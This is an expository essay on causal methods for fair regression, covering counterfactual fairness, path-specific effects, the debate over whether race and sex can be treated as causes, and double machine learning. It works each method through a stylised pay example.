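# Causal Methods for Fair Regression with Categorical and Continuous Sensitive Features

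## What fair regression is and why it uses causal models

Fair regression is the task of predicting a number, such as a salary or an insurance premium, while limiting the influence of a sensitive feature on the prediction. A sensitive feature is a characteristic like race, sex or age that a law or an ethical rule protects. Legally protected characteristics differ by country. According to the thesis *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), Britain's Equality Act covers marriage and sexual orientation alongside race, sex and age, while American statutes extend to veteran status and genetic information. Causal methods add a model of what causes what, so that an analyst can trace how the sensitive feature affects the outcome and remove the unfair influences.

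Regression fits a rule that predicts a numerical outcome from a person's features. Here Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the prediction and A is the sensitive feature. Classification predicts a class instead, such as hire or reject, or repay or default. Most fairness research has dealt with classification. But Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) point out in *Fair Regression* that people who decide on admissions or loans often work from a score, such as a predicted first-year grade average, and that many of them resist yes-or-no tools because these limit their autonomy.

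### Stating fairness for a number

When the outcome is yes or no, one answer is usually favourable, and we can count how often each group gets it. Under the four-fifths rule in US federal hiring guidelines, for example, the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Regression instead predicts a number, such as a salary of 36,000, so there is no favourable answer to count. Rehill (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression with Double Machine Learning*, thinks this partly explains why the literature on fair regression is so small. He argues that fairness criteria are hard to apply without a few discrete outcomes that are easy to label positive or negative.

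Comparing average predictions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model predicts 35,000 for every woman, and predicts 25,000 for half the men and 45,000 for the other half. Both groups average 35,000, but an employer who shortlists everyone with a prediction above 40,000 will shortlist half the men and no women.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, deals with this by requiring the whole distribution of predictions to be the same in every group. Agarwal and colleagues write the condition as

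P(Ŷ ≥ z | A = a) = P(Ŷ ≥ z) for every group a and every number z.

A yes-or-no prediction has only one cut-off z to check, but a numerical prediction has a continuum of them, so the definition imposes uncountably many constraints. Agarwal and colleagues make the problem solvable by rounding predictions to a grid. Any cut-off later applied to predictions that satisfy the definition will select every group at the same rate.

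### A small causal model of pay

Demographic parity concerns the predictions alone. It is silent on how the groups came to differ, and for that one needs a vocabulary of causes. Take an invented company in which A is 0 for half the staff and 1 for the other half, M is a score for experience, and Y is pay in thousands:

M = 2A + U

Y = 30 + 3M + 4A + noise

U is the part of a person's experience that is independent of A, and it is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise has mean 0 and is independent of everything else.

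Equations like these, one per variable, make up a structural causal model. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition, in which a model consists of observed variables, background variables from outside the model (here U and the noise), a function for each observed variable that produces it from its causes, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Unlike equations in ordinary algebra, these have a direction, so changing A changes M but changing M does not change A.

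A causal diagram keeps the directions and drops the numbers:

```
      U
      |
      v
A --> M --> Y
|           ^
|           |
+-----------+
```

The real assumptions in a causal diagram are its missing arrows, because a missing arrow rules out a direct influence, while an arrow only allows for one. This diagram, for example, has no arrow from U to A and no hidden variable that influences both A and M.

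M is a mediator: A influences it, and it in turn influences Y. Putting the equation for M into the equation for Y gives

Y = 30 + 3(2A + U) + 4A + noise = 30 + 10A + 3U + noise.

So the groups differ by 10 on average, which is the total effect of A on pay. Of this, 4 is the direct effect and 6 is the indirect effect through M (a difference of 2 points of experience, each adding 3 to pay).

A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them move together without either causing the other. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used a tool called COMPAS to predict re-offending, and it classed non-white people as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than white people. In Plečko and Bareinboim's diagram of this case, the number of prior offences is a mediator between race and the prediction. Age and sex are confounders, because they may be associated with race but race does not cause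 them.

A potential outcome is the value Y would take for a given person if A had a given value. To find it in a structural causal model, we replace the equation for A with the chosen value and keep the person's background variables fixed. For example, a person with A = 0 and U = 1.5 has M = 1.5 and expected pay of 34.5. If A were 1 for the same person, with the same U, M would be 3.5 and the counterfactual expected pay would be 30 + 10.5 + 4 = 44.5.

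### Why leaving A out fails

Deleting A from the data before fitting the model, an approach called fairness through unawareness, can leave the model unfair because other features, such as where someone lives, act as proxies for A (*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, 2025). Amazon had this problem with a hiring tool that it began developing in 2014 and abandoned a year later. Rehill recounts that successful employees in the historical data had mostly not attended a women's college or captained a women's sports team, and the tool discriminated against women. Economists had already met the same problem in pricing and eligibility rules. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, name zip codes and credit scores as the contentious variables and propose a way to eliminate proxy effects that loses less accuracy than banning such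 variables outright.

In the pay example, we can calculate exactly how much gets through. The best linear prediction of Y from M alone has slope Cov(M, Y) / Var(M), so we need the covariance of M and Y and the variance of M.

Since A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, its variance is 1/4. Then

Var(M) = 2² × 1/4 + 1 = 2

Cov(M, A) = 2 × 1/4 = 1/2

Cov(M, Y) = 3 × Var(M) + 4 × Cov(M, A) = 6 + 2 = 8.

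The slope is 8/2 = 4. The line has to pass through the averages, which are 1 for M and 30 + 3 + 2 = 35 for Y, so the intercept is 35 − 4 = 31. The fitted model is

Ŷ = 31 + 4M.

Experience really pays 3 per point, and the fitted line puts it at 4. The extra 1 belongs to A. *omitted variable bias* (2015), a note that works through the same kind of case with wages, years of education and race, starts from the same slope formula. Here it gives

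slope = 3 + 4 × Cov(M, A) / Var(M) = 3 + 4 × 1/4 = 4.

The surplus disappears only if A has no direct effect on pay or no correlation with M. In either case, fairness would have been much less of a concern.

The average of M is 0 in one group and 2 in the other, so the average predictions are 31 and 39. Deleting A has reduced the gap from 10 to 8. The remaining gap includes all of the 6 that runs through experience and half of the direct effect of 4, which is now attributed to M. A more flexible algorithm doesn't help, because the best possible prediction from M, which is a curve, captures more of the information about A that M contains and leaves a gap of about 8.2.

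The model also overestimates earnings for people with A = 0 and M = 2, predicting 39 when their average is 36, and underestimates them for people with A = 1 and M = 0, predicting 31 when their average is 34. A regression on both M and A would have recovered the true coefficients, 3 for M and 4 for A. An analyst who wants to keep A's influence out of the coefficient on M therefore needs data on A when fitting the model.

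### Constraints on group statistics

Before causal methods, researchers made regression fair by constraining statistics of the predictions, and this approach is still used. Agarwal and colleagues minimise the expected prediction error subject to demographic parity, with an adjustable limit on how far each group's distribution of predictions may differ from the overall one. They also offer bounded group loss, which instead caps the average error within each group. *Nonconvex Optimization for Regression with Fairness Constraints* (Komiyama, Takeda and colleagues, 2018) caps the share of the predictions' variance that the sensitive features explain, at a level the user picks between 0 and 1. The method first subtracts from each ordinary feature the part that A predicts linearly, which in the pay example turns M into U (up to a constant), and then weights A and U separately. The full model, 30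 + 10A + 3U, has variance 25 from A and 9 from U, so A explains 74% of it. For the "unaware" model the share is still 50%. A cap of 0 leaves 35 + 3U. The method accepts numerical sensitive features such as age, and Scutari (2026) maintains an R implementation in *fairml*.

Much of the recent work in this area concerns how much parity to require. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) argues that full parity often greatly reduces accuracy in parts of the distribution where disparities are not a concern, so it imposes parity only at chosen quantiles or thresholds. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) targets only the average prediction at each value of A. This allows for continuous sensitive features but leaves the rest of the distribution unconstrained, as in the example of men and women above.

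None of these constraints depends on how a gap arose. In the full pay model, the weight of 10 on A is the sum of a direct effect of 4 and an indirect effect of 6, and a cap on variance shrinks that sum. If the company regards experience as a proper ground for pay and the direct effect as discrimination, it wants a gap of 6, but neither parity nor a variance cap lets it specify that gap. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) object to statistical parity on these grounds in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*. If age and race are related to the number of prior offences, and a court considers prior offences necessary for judging risk, then the court cannot achieve parity without excluding prior offences altogether.

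Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate the point with graduate admissions at Berkeley, where men were 14 percentage points more likely than women to get in. In their first model, men apply more often to departments with higher admission rates, and sex plays no part in the decision itself (a 0.2 difference in choice of department times a 0.7 difference in the chance of admission gives 0.14). In their second, the university adds 0.14 to a man's chance of admission. Both models produce the same gap, but a court would presumably treat the two universities very differently.

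Richer data doesn't always show which causal model is wrong, though it would in the Berkeley case, where one could compare men and women within each department. In the pay company, suppose that A is religion and that a third variable Z, region of birth, influences both religion and experience. Let Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, A = Z and M = 2Z + U, with the pay equation as before. A, M and Y then have exactly the same joint distribution as in the original company, so no statistic of these three variables can distinguish the two companies, however many employees they have. But A no longer influences M, so changing a person's religion without changing their birthplace would raise their pay by 4, rather than by 10 as in the original company.

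### The fundamental problem of causal inference

Data alone can't decide the matter because no one is observed under both values of A. The effect of a cause on a person is the difference between two potential outcomes, and we can never observe both for the same person. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, the statistician Paul Holland (1986) named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The employee who earns about 34.5 with A = 0 would have earned about 44.5 with A = 1, but the payroll data include only the first figure.

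Holland saw two ways around the problem. A scientist can assume that things stay the same across time or between units, as we do when we flick a light switch and assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. A statistician can give up on the individual and estimate an average effect from different people. The statistician's approach works in the original company, where A is independent of U, so the difference of 10 between the groups is the average effect of A. In the company with the hidden birthplace, the same calculation also gives 10, but the average effect is 4. Both approaches rest on assumptions that usually cannot be tested with the data. Similarly, Plečko and Bareinboim cite a general theorem that observational data alone almost never determine the distribution of counterfactuals.

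A structural causal model supplies the missing assumptions and makes them explicit, so other people can dispute them. If an analyst's diagram shows no hidden common cause of A and M, a colleague who knows about birthplaces can object. However, an error in the diagram carries over into the result. As Rehill concedes, nobody can directly measure whether a model meets a criterion like counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would have the same distribution if A had been different.

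Holland held that a cause must be something each person could have been exposed to or not. Schooling can be a cause of a test score, he wrote, "whereas the student's race or gender cannot." Causal fairness methods still treat A as a variable like any other. That seems defensible to the extent that somebody can specify what changing A would involve. The equations define that change in the pay example, but for a real payroll the analyst has to define it, and the choice matters. Changing only the sex on the application form would leave a person's experience as it is, while being a different sex from birth might have changed most of it.

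## Deciding which effects of the sensitive feature are unfair

The modeller first chooses which effects of A the prediction may keep. In the pay example, A raises average pay by 10, and someone has to decide whether all 10 is unfair or only the direct effect of 4. An employee's predicted salary depends on the answer. More payroll data won't settle this, because the question is what the company owes its staff.

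### Removing every effect

The best-known definition removes everything. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. With M standing for the ordinary features, the condition is

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | M = m, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | M = m, A = a)

for every y and every value a′ that A can take. The subscript A←a′ means that we set A to a′ in the causal model and let the change run on through everything A influences. The terms after the bar are the same on both sides because both sides concern the same person, whose actual features are m and a.

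The employee with A = 0 and M = 1.5 would have M = 3.5 if A were 1. The "unaware" model, 31 + 4M, would then predict 45 instead of 37, so it is not counterfactually fair. A prediction that depends only on U would not change. Kusner and colleagues prove more generally that any function of variables that A does not influence, directly or through other variables, is counterfactually fair.

In the pay example this leads to

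Ŷ = 30 + 3U,

which is what each person would earn on average if A were 0. The groups no longer differ at all. Adding 5 to every prediction would restore the company's average of 35 without changing anything about fairness. This rule also satisfies demographic parity, since U has the same distribution in both groups, although the two criteria are not the same in general, as *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) insists.

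Kusner and colleagues require fairness for each individual. They rejected a weaker rule, under which only the average prediction must stay the same when we change A for everybody, because half the population could then suffer strong discrimination while the other half benefited from it.

In one car insurance example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. People of a certain race prefer red cars too, but drive no worse than anyone else, so an insurer who prices on colour alone overcharges people of that race. In a linear model, regressing accidents on both colour and race removes the part of the colour preference that comes from race and leaves the part that comes from aggressiveness, so ordinary regression is counterfactually fair here if it includes race.

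### The law school experiment

U is not observed, so the modeller has to infer it using assumptions. Kusner and colleagues described three levels of assumptions. At level 1, the modeller uses only observed features that A does not influence. This requires no equations, but such features may not exist. At level 2, the modeller posits a hidden cause, specifies a probabilistic model of how it produces the observed features, and estimates its value for each person. At level 3, the modeller writes each feature as a function of its causes plus an error term, and uses the errors as inputs. In the pay example, U is such an error, M − 2A.

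They tested this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average grade from earlier grades (GPA) and the entrance exam (LSAT), without the influence of race and sex. They believed that race and sex affect both GPA and LSAT, so level 1 had no features to use. For level 2, they assumed that a hidden variable, "knowledge", affects all three scores. For level 3, they regressed GPA and LSAT on race and sex and kept the residuals. They trained each model on 80% of the students and measured the root mean squared error on the rest.

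| Model | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Level 3 | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Level 2 | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models' errors were about 5% higher than the full model's at level 3 and 6% higher at level 2. I would not take this as strong evidence that fairness made the predictions worse, because the error is measured against first-year grades, which Kusner and colleagues themselves suspect are biased.

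Kusner and colleagues also simulated the same students with a different race or sex. The predictions of the full and unaware models shifted when race changed but barely moved when sex did, because sex had little effect on GPA or LSAT in these data. This test assumes the level 2 model is true. They concede that even experimental data generally can't falsify such a model's equations.

Later researchers tried to recover some of the lost accuracy. Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023) showed in *Counterfactually Fair Representation* that a model can use features that A influences and still be counterfactually fair if it combines each person's actual and counterfactual features in a way that doesn't depend on which is which, such as averaging them. In the pay example, that average is U + 1 in either group, so it provides no information beyond U.

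### Splitting the total effect

A modeller who wants to keep some influences of A needs to separate them. Write Y(a) for the pay a person would receive if A were a, and Y(a, M(a′)) for the pay if A were a but experience took the value it would have had under a′. Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, use this notation for the total and direct effects, and Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, give the matching indirect effect. In the pay company:

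Total effect: E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = 40 − 30 = 10

Direct effect: E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)] = 34 − 30 = 4

Indirect effect: E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0)] = 36 − 30 = 6

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total because the equations are linear, with no interaction between A and M.

With more than one mediator, we can define a path-specific effect, which is the influence A has along a chosen set of paths. We set A = 1 along those paths and A = 0 along all others, then compare the resulting pay with pay when A = 0 throughout. Nabi and Benkeser leave the choice of unfair paths to people who know the setting, but some choices give effects that data cannot determine. Suppose experience also determines job grade, and grade determines pay. A company might accept the effect of experience on pay within a grade but object to the effect that runs through grade. To separate them, it would need to know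 what someone's pay would be if experience were at its A = 1 level in determining grade but at its A = 0 level in determining pay within that grade. Nabi and Benkeser show that even a correct diagram and unlimited data do not determine such an effect.

A gap can also include a part that A does not cause. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) sort the ordinary features into mediators and confounders, and call the association that runs through confounders the spurious effect. In the company where birthplace shaped both religion and experience, the spurious effect accounts for 6 of the gap of 10.

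That classification changes what counterfactual fairness requires. Religion does not influence experience in that company, so a prediction based on M is counterfactually fair, even though it leaves a gap of 6 between the religions. For such cases, Kusner and colleagues propose that the causes of a sensitive feature should normally count as sensitive too. For example, if race is sensitive, so is the mother's race. An analyst who accepts this would treat birthplace as part of A and remove its influence as well.

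### Parity along each path

Most earlier work on path-specific fairness set the effect along forbidden paths to zero but did not constrain the effect along permitted ones. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that effects along permitted paths should be constrained too. They state both requirements in terms of contrasts. A contrast is the difference in an outcome between two chosen values of the sensitive feature, and it can be measured along a single path.

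Causal statistical parity requires that the direct, indirect and spurious contrasts in the prediction all be zero. A modeller can impose it on only some of them. Causal predictive parity requires that a contrast in the prediction equal the same contrast in the actual outcome:

E[Ŷ_{C₁} | E] − E[Ŷ_{C₀} | E] = E[Y_{C₁} | E] − E[Y_{C₀} | E]

Here C₀ and C₁ are the two settings under comparison, and E picks out the people for whom we compare them. (Edström and colleagues replace the contrasts with derivatives, for features such as age.)

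The names come from two older criteria, statistical parity and predictive parity. Ordinary predictive parity holds when people with the same prediction have the same distribution of outcomes, whatever their group. No prediction can satisfy both criteria unless the outcome is unrelated to A. Plečko and Bareinboim see the two as ends of a range, with statistical parity resulting when every path is forbidden and predictive parity when every path is allowed.

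Suppose the pay company forbids the direct path and permits the path through experience. Then the direct effect on the prediction must be 0 and the indirect effect must be 6. Dropping 4A from the pay equation and adding 2 to keep the average gives

Ŷ = 32 + 3M,

with group averages of 32 and 38. The unaware model, 31 + 4M, has no direct effect either, so a rule about forbidden paths alone would let it through. Its indirect effect is 8, though, and experience accounts for only 6 in actual pay, so it fails causal predictive parity.

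| Prediction | Gap between groups | Gap at equal experience | Added mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 + 3M + 4A (nothing removed) | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 31 + 4M (A deleted) | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 32 + 3M (direct effect removed) | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 30 + 3U (everything removed) | 0 | −6 | 50 (25 after adding 5 to everyone) |

People will disagree about the −6 in the last row. Of two employees with M = 2, the one with A = 0 has U = 2 and a predicted salary of 36, while the one with A = 1 has U = 0 and a predicted salary of 30. The rule discriminates against the second employee if experience is a fair basis for pay, but it corrects for an unjust advantage if that is how the second employee got the experience. An auditor who counts M and A as the rule's inputs, instead of U, could even record a direct effect of −6 and an indirect effect of 6, which cancel.

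### What makes a path permissible

Plečko and Bareinboim link direct effects to disparate treatment, the doctrine in American discrimination law that forbids treating similar people differently because of a protected characteristic. They link indirect effects to disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group. An employer may defend such a practice as a business necessity, meaning that the feature it uses is relevant to the job.

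For 32 + 3M to be fair, I think "necessity" has to require at least two things. First, experience must make people better at the work, by enough to justify 3 per point. Causal predictive parity can't establish this, because it reproduces whatever the company has paid for experience in the past. Second, the company itself must not have produced the difference in experience. If its managers gave the better projects to staff with A = 1, then the path through M carries the company's own discrimination, and calling M a necessity would make that discrimination look legitimate.

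Plečko and Bareinboim say that social consensus and legal requirements usually determine which paths are necessary. In their COMPAS example, they imagine a court that permits differences due to age and sex but forbids both the direct effect of race and its effect through criminal records. The direct effect was about zero on actual re-offending and 6 percentage points on the tool's predictions. Criminal records added 5.1 points to the racial gap in re-offending and 7.7 points to the gap in predictions. The tool therefore fails under that ruling, and it would fail on the direct effect alone even if the court permitted criminal records. However, Plečko and Bareinboim call their choice of permitted paths arbitrary. A company that declares its own criteria necessary has a conflict of interest, so the decision should at least lie with someone who can overrule the company.

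A path that is allowed in a prediction may not be allowed in every decision based on that prediction. If the company shortlists everyone whose prediction, 32 + 3M, exceeds 40, it will pick about 25% of people with A = 1 and 0.4% of those with A = 0. *Mind the Gap* (2024) therefore distinguishes weak from strong business necessity. Both require the effect along the path to be the same for the score as for the real outcome. Weak necessity also requires that the step from score to decision add nothing to the effect along that path, while strong necessity does not constrain that step.

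### Whether race or gender can change alone

All of these definitions assume we can make sense of a person with a different A and the same U. Several legal scholars and philosophers think we can't do this for race and gender. Holland worried that nobody can assign a person's race. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, regards that as a practical problem with workarounds, such as sending employers identical applications under different names.

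Kohler-Hausmann objects that we can treat race as something to switch on otherwise identical people only if we reduce it to its signs, such as skin colour or a name. On the constructivist view, which most academics and judges say they hold, racial categories are the product of slavery, segregation, immigration law and other social practices. These categories shape how people interpret everything else about a person, so two people can't be identical in all but race. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that calling something discrimination both describes and condemns it, and that we need a moral theory to detect discrimination because a counterfactual comparison alone can't.

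*What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) objects to treating sex as a cause in causal diagrams. An arrow from sex to choice of department presupposes that sex would still mean what it does if it had no bearing on what people study. But a person's beliefs and practices make up their religion rather than being effects of it, and the same may be true of sex and the features drawn downstream of it. The objection still applies when the analyst distinguishes fair paths from unfair ones because, as an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) points out, the analyst is still changing race at the top of the diagram and tracing the effects down.

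It can also be unclear what the column labelled "race" contains. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) argue in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that race is a relation between people and institutions, and that fairness research wrongly treats it as a fixed attribute of individuals. They asked one of the journalists who analysed COMPAS how Broward County had classified defendants by race, and he did not know. A sociologist told them that a person's recorded race can differ between records within a single jurisdiction.

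Kusner and colleagues had anticipated part of this, and called it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They suggested that a change of race is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be feasible even if all of them together are not. For instance, changing the name on an application changes the employer's perception of race. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reply that this only makes race convenient for causal modelling, since we can't say what a perception of race is without a theory of race. They want modellers to state which theory they hold, and why, before computing any counterfactual. Rehill, whose regression method depends on such counterfactuals, grants that a feature problematic enough to need protection is probably also hard to define and to imagine changing.

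I think *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) has a better reply for a limited class of cases. When researchers sent employers similar résumés under stereotypically white or black names, white names received 50% more callbacks. Changing a signal of race, without changing race itself, was enough to reveal discrimination by those employers. Nobody had to imagine how an applicant's life would have gone if they had been of another race. But the reply covers only what happens once a decision-maker perceives the signal. Weinberger says of an earlier proposal to study the perception of race instead of race that the perception of the employer now judging a candidate can't explain how the candidate got their qualifications.

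The strongest general reply I know of is *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025). It accepts that names, schooling and social position may be part of what race is, and puts race in a separate, coarser model. Its analogy is a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson object, it is true both that it pecks because the object is crimson and that it pecks because the object is red, since changing red to blue has the same effect whichever shades we use. Race can likewise be a cause if different ways of changing its components have roughly the same effect on the outcome. Whether they do is largely an empirical question.

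This answers the objection that the counterfactual is meaningless, but it does not settle which features should change along with race or gender. Mossé and colleagues give the example of a man fired for being attracted to men. The US Supreme Court majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Mossé and colleagues accept that choosing between these comparisons requires a moral judgment.

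### The gender pay gap

Berarducci and colleagues analysed gender and income in the Adult data set from the US census. Women were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to earn $50,000 or less. With education as a confounder and working hours as a mediator, the direct effect of gender was about 16 points. They then replaced education with two other confounders, "relationship" and native country, and added occupation as a mediator. The gap was now about 17 points, but the total effect of gender fell to 0.5 points, and they attributed nearly all the rest to "relationship". They interpreted the second result as showing no substantial discrimination.

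The analysts treated "relationship", which takes values such as husband and wife, as a confounder. Gender should not influence a confounder, but it determines which of those two words applies. Almost no women in the data are husbands, so there is hardly anyone to compare with the men who are. Critics can fairly cite this as a case where holding all else fixed makes no sense, but a defender of causal methods can equally say that the analysts broke their own rules and that a better diagram would have avoided the problem.

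The two sides are easier to separate in the pay company example. Let A be 1 for men and 0 for women. The objection is fairly weak against the direct effect of A, which is 4, because we could show managers the same personnel file under a man's name and a woman's name and see what salary they propose. The analyst needs only the pay equation to predict with 32 + 3M, and doesn't have to say how much experience a woman would have had as a man.

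Removing all 10 requires that. Suppose the difference in experience comes from career breaks to raise children. A constructivist will say the expectation to take those breaks is part of what being a woman means in that society. We can count it that way under Mossé and colleagues' approach, but then we have to ask whether gender has roughly the same effect for all women, and it may not. Say half the women are mothers, who lose 4 points of experience, and the other women lose none. The average loss is still 2, so the analyst would fit the same model, M = 2A + U. The rule 30 + 3U would then put mothers 6 below comparable men and other women 6 above them, with no gap between the sexes on average. The analyst could add parenthood to the model, but would first have to decide whether it is a mediator or part of what A means.

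## Removing the sensitive feature's influence with double machine learning

The prediction 30 + 3U removes every effect of A, but payroll data don't include U. The analyst therefore has to estimate how much of each person's experience comes from A and subtract it. Kusner and colleagues did this for law students with linear regressions. Rehill does it with any machine learning model, such as a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. He adapts double machine learning, a technique economists use to estimate causal effects. The analyst uses flexible models to predict some variables from others, subtracts the predictions, and works with the remainders.

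### The procedure

Rehill assumes that two equations describe the data:

Y = f(M) + g(A) + noise

M = h(A) + U

If there are several ordinary features, each has its own h and its own U. The first equation assumes additive separability, meaning that the sensitive and ordinary features contribute separate terms to the outcome, with no interaction. For example, A can raise pay by 4 and a point of experience can raise it by 3, but a point of experience must raise pay by the same amount in both groups.

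The procedure has five steps.

1. Divide the people at random into equal parts, or folds (Rehill uses ten).
2. On nine of the folds, fit one model that predicts M from A and another that predicts Y from A. Use both to make predictions for the tenth fold. Repeat until every fold has been the one left out.
3. Subtract these predictions from the actual values, which leaves a residual of M and a residual of Y for each person.
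4. Fit any regression model that predicts the residual of Y from the residual of M.
5. To each prediction of that model, add the predicted Y for a base case, which is one fixed value of A, the same for everybody.

The models in step 2 are nuisance models, meaning that the correction needs them but they are not the aim. In the pay example, with plenty of data, they come out as 2A for experience and 30 + 10A for pay. The residuals are then U and 3U + noise, the final model is 3U, and a base case of A = 0 adds 30. Here are two employees with the same experience:

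| | A = 0 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience, M | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Actual pay, Y | 36 | 38 |
| M predicted from A | 0 | 2 |
| Y predicted from A | 30 | 40 |
| Residual of M | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Residual of Y | 6 | −2 |
| Final model, 3 × residual of M | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Prediction, Ŷ | 34.5 | 28.5 |

The method uses the residual of Y only in training, so it works for applicants who have no pay yet. But it requires their value of A to compute the residual of M, and the law in some markets restricts that use.

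A base case of A = 1 would add 40 instead of 30, raising everyone's prediction by 10. The differences between people would stay the same, so Rehill regards the choice of base case as irrelevant to fairness. He suggests using the characteristics of a non-marginalised group or the median characteristics.

The nuisance model for pay captures the total effect of A (10), not just the direct effect (4). Rehill's notation obscures this because it uses the same symbol for the nuisance model and the separate term in the outcome equation.

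### The theorem behind the subtraction

For linear models, the subtraction rests on the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem. Take the coefficient on M in a regression of Y on both M and A. A regression of the residual of Y on the residual of M gives exactly the same coefficient. The economists Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh published a version in 1933, when their colleagues were arguing about how to remove time trends from economic data, and Michael Lovell extended it to any set of variables in 1963. In the pay example,

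slope = Cov(U, 3U + noise) / Var(U) = 3,

whereas the regression on raw experience gave 4.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) adds that residualising experience (M) is crucial but residualising pay (Y) is not. Regressing raw pay on U, the residual of M, also gives a slope of 3. If the analyst subtracts A's influence from pay but not from experience, the slope is Cov(M, 3U + noise) / Var(M) = 3/2, half the correct value.

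A company that wants to keep the path through experience can also use the theorem. It can estimate the slope of 3 from the residuals, apply that slope to raw experience, and reset the average, which gives 32 + 3M.

### When the equations are wrong

Additive separability is a strong assumption about pay, since discrimination could easily be an interaction in which managers reward men more than women for the same experience. Suppose a point of experience pays 3 when A = 0 and 5 when A = 1. The residuals of pay are then 3U in the first group and 5U in the second, and a final model that uses only U fits the average, 4U. With A = 0 as the base case, the model predicts 30 + 4U. This prediction is counterfactually fair because it depends only on U, but people would earn 30 + 3U on average in the base case.

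A curved f causes the same error even without an interaction. If pay is 30 + M² + 4A, the method predicts 30 + U² + 2U for the base case A = 0, but the correct prediction is 30 + U². The theorem doesn't rule out this error because it covers only linear regression.

Rehill defends separability partly on moral grounds. Past research on differences in ability between races and sexes often relied on poor measurement and helped to justify existing hierarchies, so he thinks it safest to treat group differences as errors of measurement or modelling. This argument supports assuming that ability has the same distribution in every group, but separability also requires employers to reward ability equally across groups, which the argument doesn't support. Later methods relax the separability assumption.

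He also writes that the method needs no assumption about confounding, because it does not estimate a causal effect. This seems wrong if the predictions must be counterfactually fair. The company where birthplace shapes both religion and experience has the same data as the original one, so the method again predicts 30 + 3(M − 2A). But in this company, changing someone's religion would not change their experience. Someone with A = 1 and M = 2 gets a prediction of 30, but would get 36 with A = 0 and the same birthplace.

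### Flexible models and cross-fitting

*Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) estimates one number, such as the effect of a policy, while adjusting for many other variables. Machine learning models can handle that many variables, but they shrink or smooth their estimates to avoid fitting noise, which biases the estimated effect. Residualising both the policy variable and the outcome reduces this bias, because the remaining bias depends on the product of the errors of the two nuisance models, which predict the policy variable and the outcome from the other variables.

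In the pay example, suppose both nuisance models understate A's influence by 10%, giving 1.8A for experience and 30 + 9A for pay. The residuals are then U + 0.2A and 3U + A + noise, and the slope between them is 3.05/1.01 = 3.02, very close to 3. Residualising only experience would give 3.5/1.01 = 3.47. So residualising Y is worth doing when the nuisance models are imperfect, although the theorem doesn't require it.

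Rehill treats A as the variables to adjust for and the ordinary features as the policy. He fits a predictive model instead of the single slope and argues that the counterfactual predictions keep the good statistical properties of the original method, but this seems not to hold in the same numerical example. The final prediction there is 3.02 × (U + 0.2A) plus a constant, which leaves a gap of 0.6 between the groups, or 10% of the indirect effect. The slope's error is small because it depends on the product of two small errors, but the error in the residual of M passes directly into each person's prediction. Rehill and Biddle (2023) also warn, in *Fairness Implications of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Machine Learning Methods*, that such corrections are only as good as the nuisance models.

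Cross-fitting, the rotation in step 2, computes each person's auxiliary predictions with a model trained on other people. Without it, a flexible model partly reproduces the data it was fitted to. Suppose a group has four members and the nuisance model predicts each member's experience as the group average. That average includes the member's own experience, so the residual is only three quarters of the difference between that member's experience and the average of the other three. In a group of one, the residual would always be zero.

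Skipping cross-fitting can bias the estimate substantially. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which the true effect was zero and six of the nuisance model's 200 inputs mattered. With 1,000 observations and no cross-fitting, boosted trees (a method that adds up many small decision trees) gave estimates that were 0.37 too high on average, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained zero. With cross-fitting, the bias was −0.02 and about 96% of the intervals contained zero.

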